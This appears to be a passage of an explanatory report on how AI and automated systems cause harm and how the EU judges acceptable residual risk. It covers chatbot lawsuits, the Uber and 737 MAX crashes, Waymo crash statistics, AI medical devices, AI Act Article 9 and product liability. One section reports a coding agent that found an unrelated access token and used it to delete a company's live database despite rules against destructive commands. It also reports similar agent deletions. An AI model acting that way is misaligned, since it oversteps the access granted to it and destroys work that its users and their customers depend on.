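Several families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over deaths and other serious harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character AI after her 14-year-old son, who had fallen in love with one of its chatbots, killed himself. She alleges that the platform lacked proper safeguards against sexual and suicidal conversations with teenagers. Other families have since made similar claims against the company, alleging among other things that its design isolates children from friends and relatives and makes them dependent.

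In June 2025, the state of Utah sued Snap, partly over My AI. In *Raine v OpenAI*, filed that August, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT guided him to do so. BEUC lists both cases in its May 2026 report and describes the claims as allegations. It also cites press reports of adults whose delusions or suicidal thoughts grew worse during long exchanges with chatbots.

The complaints are evidence that serious harm may have occurred, but they can't show how often it occurs. Families sue over the worst outcomes, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to go to court. Even in a single case, a transcript can show what the chatbot wrote but not what the user would have done without it, and a settlement wouldn't resolve that question.

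Regulators may find it easier to act against a companion app on grounds other than manipulation. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. According to BEUC, Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for using personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages properly. None of these findings required proof that the app had made anyone dependent. Luka could correct all three faults and still offer a companion that users find hard to leave.

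## Why injury and property damage still occur

Physical harm leaves clearer traces than dependence on a chatbot. Police record crashes, hospitals treat the injured, and engineers can inspect the wreckage for a broken part. But in some accidents with automated systems, no part has broken, and the system did what its designers had specified, in a situation they had not planned for.

### Broken parts and gaps in the design

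The car industry has separate standards for two causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies".

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), these insufficiencies can be incomplete requirements or technical limitations. Requirements are incomplete if, for example, nobody specified what a car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. A technical limitation might be a working camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at night. Either can stay harmless for years until a particular circumstance, called a "triggering condition", causes dangerous behaviour.

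Engineers can protect a car against a broken camera by fitting a second one. But if a working camera misses a person in a dark coat, an identical one would miss them too.

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road, and the system stops in time | Low sun dazzles the camera, as engineers found in testing |
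| **Unknown** | An oddly shaped trailer that nobody tested, but which the system handles well | An oddly shaped trailer that nobody tested, and which the system mistakes for a bridge |

The aim is to reduce the risk in both hazardous boxes to an acceptable level. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers must evaluate known situations explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The number of situations in a box is a poor guide to its risk, which also depends on how often each one occurs and how badly it could hurt someone.

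The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate acts that clearly violate the system's intended use.

### Why the search for unknown hazards has no end

A hypothetical example shows why testing becomes less productive. A new driverless car mishandles 100 common kinds of situation, each encountered on average once per million miles, and 10,000 rare kinds, each encountered on average once per billion miles. Engineers discover each kind the first time a test car encounters it, and always fix it perfectly. If encounters are random, the chance that a given kind is still undiscovered after m miles is e^(−rm), where r is its average number of occurrences per mile.

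| Test miles | Common kinds still unknown | Rare kinds still unknown | Meetings with unknown hazards per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 110 |
| 1 million | 37 | 9,990 | 47 |
| 10 million | 0 | 9,900 | 9.9 |
| 100 million | 0 | 9,048 | 9.0 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 3,679 | 3.7 |

Testing over the first ten million miles removes over 90 per cent of the dangerous encounters. Testing over the next 90 million miles removes only about 9 per cent of the rest, which are spread over thousands of situations that the test cars will probably never meet.

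Real engineers would not know there were 10,000 rare kinds, so they could not calculate the last column. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. Simulators can stage rare events on demand, but only those that someone has thought of or a program can generate. Completing any number of test miles without failure sets an upper limit on a car's failure rate but cannot prove that the rate is zero.

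Drift also creates new hazards after release, as it did when rental scooters filled cities. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard therefore requires continued monitoring, which can include checking whether the original estimate of residual risk was accurate.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

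The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly three seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

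The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To stop false alarms from causing violent braking, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, during which the operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the crash was unavoidable by the end of that second, and that the car was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

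Several safeguards outside Uber's software also failed:

| Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Uber had deactivated them for when its software was driving |
| The operator in the driver's seat | She was looking away from the road |
| A second operator | Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one |
| Company supervision | Uber did too little to make sure that operators watched the road |
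| State regulation | Arizona's oversight of test vehicles was insufficient |

In later testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed, according to Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* (2019).

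Blaming the operator first is accurate but incomplete, because Uber's decisions made safety depend more on that one person. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own and removed the second operator. The remaining operator had to watch a machine that usually needed no help, and the seemingly numerous safeguards all shared this weak point. The situation was foreseeable, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks. A better analysis could have closed this gap in the requirements before anyone was hurt.

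### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved software that used no machine learning. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the angle was normal.

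A part had failed, but MCAS then worked as specified. The accidents therefore combined a failed part with an inadequate specification, two causes that the car industry's standards treat separately. Comparing the readings from both sensors would have exposed the false one.

Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a failure. It assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to respond within about four seconds, but this safeguard had several weaknesses:

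- **Information.** Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.
- **Warnings.** An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. Meanwhile, the false reading set off other alarms that competed for the pilots' attention.
- **Repetition.** Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they stopped. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

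The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same plane. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the tail's motor and landed safely. Human intervention could prevent a crash, but whether it did depended on who was on board.

After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use that procedure. The FAA estimated internally that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but at high speed they could not turn the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

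Boeing eventually redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. These changes reduce the hazard itself, whereas the earlier instructions were mainly meant to improve pilots' response to it.

### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

Driverless taxis have no operator in the car to take over, but Waymo's have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Its figures for 271 million miles imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

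The comparison depends on counting the same things for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US regulators require, and include any crash with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault. The human crash rate comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied this approach to the first 56.7 million miles.

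People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes, instead of 82 per cent.

A more important limit is that the benchmark covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says no public data would allow the same comparison with taxi drivers, or a reliable one with sober drivers alone. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, but they do not show how much safer the cars are than the professional driver a passenger might otherwise have hired. The advantage also varies by place, from 65 per cent fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90 per cent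 fewer in San Francisco.

### Who is hurt when fewer people are hurt

Over the 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had. Some of the 182 may have happened only because a computer was driving.

| Of the 182 crashes, number that human drivers would also have had | Crashes prevented | New crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 841 | 0 |
| 100 | 923 | 82 |
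| 0 | 1,023 | 182 |

The net benefit is 841 in every row, so it is impossible to tell from crash totals which row is closest to the truth. Unless it is the top row, some people suffered injuries they would have avoided with a human driver, even though far more people escaped injury.

The types of crash suggest that the technology changes the mix of accidents as well as reducing their number. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of the 182. Some of these may have happened because a human driver ran into a Waymo car that was driving well, and others because the car braked where a person would not have, but the totals do not separate these cases.

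Minor property damage is harder to compare. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Human drivers rarely report such contacts, so Waymo gives no comparable figure for them.

### What the recalls add

Waymo's recent recalls concern how its cars behave in unusual situations. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

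In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's motorways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars entering closed motorway lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.

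Closed roads were therefore a known hazard by June, but a related problem needed another recall five months later. A software fix may also fail. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into that fix because most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

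Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus problem and no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so neither affects its injury rate. Its comparison with human drivers also leaves out motorways. The record on city streets is still strong evidence of fewer injuries, but when a car passes a school bus without hitting a child, those miles count as safe.

### Injuries in the operating room

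Medicine has no measure of harm equivalent to crashes per million miles. This matters for devices such as the TruDi Navigation System, which helps ear, nose and throat surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head. Its maker announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years before AI was added to a medical device, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). After the addition, from late 2021 to November 2025, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured.

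Reports increased from about three a year to 25. But they do not include the number of operations, and if surgeons used the device nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity about the AI could also have made hospitals more likely to report problems.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI in the TruDi system contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. This evidence does not establish whether the AI injured anyone.

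*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, or 4.8 per cent. The rate was higher, at 7.8 per cent, among the 218 devices without clinical performance studies, though the paper cautions that the numbers are small. The most common type of problem concerned how people used the software, rather than its output.

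A recall count is a poor measure of how many patients a device harmed or helped. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found only three devices whose evaluations measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. For nearly all the others, nobody can yet compare patient outcomes with and without the device, as Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers.

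### An agent that deleted a company's data

AI agents can also destroy valuable things that aren't physical, such as data. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

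The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It searched for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, gives the company's side.

| Safeguard | How it failed |
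|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands that the user had not requested | The agent ran one anyway |
| A test environment separate from live data | The token worked in both |
| Limited access rights | PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete data |
| Time to undo a deletion | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used deleted at once |
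| Backups | They disappeared from view along with the data, and Crane's most recent usable copy was three months old |

Crane says that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access rights. Abdelwahab says that it did, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, Railway's system accepted the command because the token was valid.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he treats as a confession. But a language model's stated reasons may not match what produced its behaviour, so the list is better evidence that the rules existed than of why the agent broke them.

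Railway later recovered the data, which reduced the harm, but rental firms had already spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, while Crane helped rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, a safeguard that works whether or not an agent follows its instructions.

Other owners have had similar losses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how a command run by an AI agent wiped the systems behind an online course platform. The owner restored the database, but the makers of a Swedish television programme seem to have been less fortunate. According to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* (2026), an agent reportedly deleted a whole season before its premiere, and with it hundreds of days of production work.

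## When the remaining risk counts as acceptable

No provider can rule out every missed obstacle, wrong refusal or deleted file, so it has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable but does not set a threshold or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and it earns money if it finds the risk acceptable and releases the system. A system whose residual risk is not acceptable may not go on the market, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary by a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject.

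### Three tests applied to a brain scan tool

Risk managers have several tests for deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable. AFAP ("as far as possible") requires them to reduce risk as much as they can, regardless of cost. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") lets them stop once further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under a third test, they weigh all the remaining risk against the system's benefits.

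Suppose a tool looks for bleeding in emergency brain scans. In the hospitals that use it, doctors working alone would miss 400 bleeds a year. With the tool they miss 100, and every missed bleed causes a serious injury. The provider is considering four further measures. (All the figures are invented.)

Let C be the yearly cost of a measure, N the number of injuries it prevents each year, and V the value of preventing one injury. The provider must take the measure if

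C ≤ D × N × V

where D is the number of times by which the cost may exceed the benefit. Plain cost–benefit analysis sets D at 1. ALARP sets it higher, to favour safety, and AFAP in effect makes it infinite. If V is €500,000 and ALARP uses a D of 3, the provider must spend up to €500,000 per injury prevented under plain cost–benefit analysis and up to €1.5 million under ALARP.

| Further measure | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury | Tests that require it |
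|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the tool on scans from older machines | €1 million | 20 | €50,000 | Cost–benefit, ALARP, AFAP |
| Add a second, separately built model | €10 million | 10 | €1 million | ALARP, AFAP |
| Collect many more examples of the rarest bleeds | €40 million | 5 | €8 million | AFAP |
| Stop the tool reading blurred scans | Almost nothing | 5, but doctors alone would miss 15 bleeds in the same scans | None prevented overall | AFAP, if it ignores lost benefits |

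Under ALARP, the provider retrains the tool and adds the second model, which leaves 70 injuries a year. Under the strictest version of AFAP, it takes all four measures and spends another €40 million, but 75 patients are injured each year because doctors read the blurred scans without the tool's help and miss more bleeds.

EU medical device law avoids this result by requiring makers to reduce risk only where this does not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which operates on tissue with electric current. Turning its power down would make it safer, but below a certain level it would no longer work, so the maker does not have to go that far.

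The same balance applies to a system as a whole. Most hospitals would accept the brain scan tool if it cut injuries from 400 to 70. They would probably reject software that caused 70 injuries a year and merely sped up paperwork, even if its provider could do nothing more to make it safer. AFAP and ALARP determine how much effort a provider must put into reducing risk, so they can't settle alone whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

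The results also depend on V and D, which are value judgements. If V were €300,000, the ALARP limit would fall to €900,000 per injury, and the provider could leave out the second model. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, some risk managers raise D as the risk grows. They think this suits AI because some of its risks are unlikely but very serious.

### The trouble with "as far as possible"

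The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the "as far as possible" (AFAP) wording but left out the reference to benefits that medical device law contains. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating, argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure and the proposal set no point at which it could stop.

Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to the industry's risk management standard, ISO 14971, because it treated AFAP much like ALARP. Under a later clarification, makers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The association of bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a product was safe enough to sell. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

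Makers now show that they have reduced risk far enough by using "state-of-the-art" measures, which in practice means roughly current good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that this lets companies set the limit themselves. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

They also acknowledge that AFAP signals that regulators will not tolerate carelessness, and that it gives a firm less room to resolve every doubt in favour of its own budget. Their evidence shows that certifiers were confused and that some firms may have hidden their reasoning, but it doesn't show that devices became less safe. Hiding documents is still a serious problem, because a regulator cannot question a trade-off it never sees.

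### How to read "technically feasible"

The wording changed during the negotiations. The table compares the Commission's proposal and the European Parliament's amendments with the final Article 9, as the European Commission publishes it.

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
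| Reducing risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Involving experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | When relevant | Not mentioned |

Some legal scholars read the final text as a relaxation that allows plain cost–benefit analysis, and several phrases support this reading. Article 9 requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. The Act also lists support for innovation among its aims.

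But "technically feasible" describes what engineers can do, whatever it costs. The provider of the brain scan tool could collect more examples of rare bleeds for €40 million, so a literal reading would require it to do so. The "appropriate balance" seems mainly to concern how the Act's requirements affect one another, as when a measure against bias reduces accuracy.

A better but still flawed argument relies on the word "reasonably". Once a provider has taken every reasonable measure, it can no longer "reasonably" mitigate the remaining risk, so that risk might fall outside Article 9. If every such risk fell outside the Article, there would be almost no residual risk to judge.

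Other scholars read Article 9 as a version of ALARP, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested as a compromise. This reading would combine strong protection with a limit on costs. But the Article mentions neither cost nor gross disproportion, so ALARP looks more like a sensible way to fill a gap than a rule the legislators wrote.

The text seems to set strict requirements for design and more flexible ones for everything else. The phrase "technically feasible" applies only to design and development. Other controls are necessary "where appropriate", which leaves room to consider cost. A provider that has taken all these measures must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may not be. Courts have not had to choose between the readings because the requirements do not apply until December 2027. Until a court rules, a provider that skips a feasible design measure to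 save money takes a legal risk.

It is also unclear whether a provider may weigh a system's benefits against its remaining risk. The legislators considered benefits when they sorted AI systems into risk levels. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A provider could cite this as a precedent, and "acceptable" is broad enough to include benefits. However, the legislators were weighing public interests, whereas a provider has a commercial interest in selling its system.

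### Whether rights can be weighed at all

In the brain scan example, every injury counted the same, but discrimination and loss of privacy have no such obvious unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that people can experience the same intrusion differently, and that a single system may affect millions of people in ways that are hard to trace. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do, as in *Bindl v Commission*, where an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

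The simplest way to quantify risk is to multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Multiplying probability by severity and adding up the results for everyone affected can make a grave but improbable harm look trivial. Suppose one system is certain to send 100,000 people a mildly annoying letter, and each letter has a severity of 1. Another has a one-in-1,000 chance of putting an innocent person in prison, with a severity of one million. The expected risk is 100,000 for the letters and 1,000 for the imprisonment, so a regulator who looked only at these totals would deal with the letters first.

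Gasiola and colleagues argue that estimating risk numerically is compatible with protecting rights if the assessor considers severity first. The assessor ranks how seriously each system could interfere with people's rights, for example as low, medium, high or very high. This requires judging that one intrusion is worse than another, as courts already do when they decide whether a restriction on a right is proportionate, but it doesn't require giving privacy a numerical value. The assessor then estimates probabilities only for the systems above a chosen level of severity. The assessor would therefore consider the possible imprisonment however improbable it was.

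They find this severity-first order in the Act itself. The ban on police use of live face recognition in public places is based on how severe the intrusion is, though it has exceptions. A system on the list of high-risk uses can leave that category if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk. These examples concern how the Act classifies systems, so they are weaker evidence about how a provider should judge residual risk under Article 9. Looking at severity first can also miss small harms to very large numbers of people, such as when a chatbot tricks a million customers into overspending by €10 each.

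Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can measure a right in this way. They see a right as a limit on what companies and governments may do, and they object that scoring it turns that limit into something to weigh against benefits. The €400 award is consistent with their view, because damages compensate a person after a violation and do not entitle an organisation to commit one in exchange for payment.

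Distinguishing a violation from the chance of one resolves part of this disagreement. If a provider accepts a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant, discrimination remains unlawful and the applicant can still rely on equality law. The provider needs some estimate of that chance to tell whether a new safeguard has reduced it. The objection is much stronger when the risk falls on a known group. Any patient might benefit from the brain scan tool or be harmed by its errors. But if a recruitment tool misreads foreign diplomas, the people who hold them are harmed every time, and faster hiring for everyone else does not compensate them.

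Letting firms choose the method also allows the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about, in which a provider picks whichever measure suits it. They recommend requiring providers to estimate risk under several interpretations, such as the chance of harm per use and per year. A firm could still argue for the figure it prefers, but others could see the figures it had passed over.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

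Van Lier and colleagues propose criteria for robots that depend less on a single number, and most of their questions also apply to other systems. They consider a residual risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Probability and severity matter, as do the number of people exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last and whether the effects are reversible. Frequent failures may be tolerable if contained and easy to repair, but low probability alone does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

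To justify a risk, an organisation has to consider who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, so their use of it doesn't show that its risks are fair.

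Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision. Van Lier and colleagues return to their playground example, where hotter summers now heat the equipment enough to burn children. An inspector who once judged the equipment safe might now have to judge it unsafe, even though it has not changed.

| Criterion | Brain scan tool | Recruitment tool that misreads foreign diplomas |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Injuries are severe and often permanent, but hospitals can count many of them | One rejection may be reversible, but the same error can recur at other employers |
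| Justified | The patients at risk are also those who benefit | Applicants bear the risk, while the employer gets most of the benefit |
| Open to revision | Hospitals can compare the tool's results with later diagnoses | Rejected applicants leave little evidence that would prompt a review |

The criteria don't set a threshold either, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether 70 injuries a year are "limited". The main advantage of the criteria over a cost calculation is that they expose unfairness that an average would hide. For example, the recruitment tool could easily pass a cost–benefit test and still fail on justification.

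A system may be untrustworthy even when its remaining risk is justified. The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have criticised the AI Act for equating acceptable risk with trustworthiness. A job applicant may have good reason to distrust a hiring tool whose provider calls its risks acceptable, for instance because the applicant cannot check that judgement or had no part in it.

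### Who else has a say

Standards bodies could narrow the provider's discretion, but so far they have chosen not to set limits. The draft European standard EN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights is informative rather than binding. If the standard eventually brings a presumption of compliance, a provider that follows it will have good evidence that its process was sound, but it will still decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

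EN 18228 is not yet finished. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by DIN, Germany's standards body. The quality management standard, EN 18286, already became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that skips the final vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome, and leaves the comments for the next version. If EN 18228 takes this route, objections to how it handles rights may not be addressed until then.

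Fraser and Bello y Villarino question whether standards bodies should decide such matters at all. Members of these bodies mostly come from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money or status to take part. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to give more guidance and affected people to contribute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

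Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to make their own assessment. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the planned human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They then notify the national authority that supervises the market. A deployer can see local risks that a provider may miss, for example when many welfare applicants in a town do not speak the official language.

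Article 27 sets no level of acceptable risk, and the deployer does not have to wait for approval. Most private employers that use recruitment software do not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and warned that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. A system that falls outside the high-risk category needs neither an Article 27 assessment nor a judgement under Article 9.

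Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing if a high risk remains, which gives an outside authority a say before any harm occurs. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. The weakness is that the organisation itself decides whether a high risk remains, so it can avoid the consultation, and possibly months of delay, by rating a high risk as medium.

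Affected people have the least formal influence. The final Article 9 omits the Parliament's wording on outside stakeholders and does not require a provider to consult them. The GDPR requires slightly more: an organisation carrying out a data protection assessment must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". A bank could ask a panel of borrowers whether they would rather have faster decisions or fewer wrong refusals. The bank would not have to follow their answer, but it would learn a preference that engineers and lawyers cannot work out from test results.

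Authorities can also overrule a provider after release. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the market authority must require the company responsible to take appropriate measures. A provider therefore cannot rely on compliance alone to keep its system on sale. But people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how probable it looked beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. A provider's written reasons from before the release can help an authority judge the decision fairly, if they include the costs the provider actually weighed.

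## Who pays for the harm that remains

An AI system can injure someone even if its provider judged the risk carefully. The victim bears the loss unless a law or a contract, such as an insurance policy, requires someone else to pay. From 9 December 2026, a change to the main EU law on injuries from products will make companies that sell AI systems liable for defects in them on the same terms as manufacturers of physical products.

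### What the new product liability law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. An AI provider now counts as a manufacturer, including when customers use its system through the cloud.

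The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter commercial use after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification.

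| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that no doctor would recognise as a condition |
| Private property, including property that the owner also uses for work | Property used only for work, and the defective product itself |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for work, even partly, and leaks of data |
| Financial losses that follow from the damage above, such as lost wages | Purely financial loss, privacy loss and discrimination on their own |

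If a faulty program ruins a laptop that a photographer uses for both work and family life, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' pictures. She can also claim the cost of recovering her family photographs, unless she can restore them for free from a backup.

Companies cannot claim compensation under this law. PocketOS would have had no case after an AI agent deleted its database, and neither would a firm whose warehouse flooded because an AI system failed to control the water network.

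If the provider is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the provider's authorised representative. A deployer is usually liable under the Directive only if it substantially modifies the system. Developers who share open-source software non-commercially are exempt, but a company that builds that software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

### What the injured person must prove

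Liability without fault does not cover every harm, because the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The brain scan tool discussed earlier still leaves 70 injuries a year under ALARP. A court could decide that the public cannot expect a tool to find every bleed, and the 70 patients would then get nothing from the provider. But under the Directive, courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. The patients could argue that the tool is such a product.

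Several rules make the claimant's task easier:

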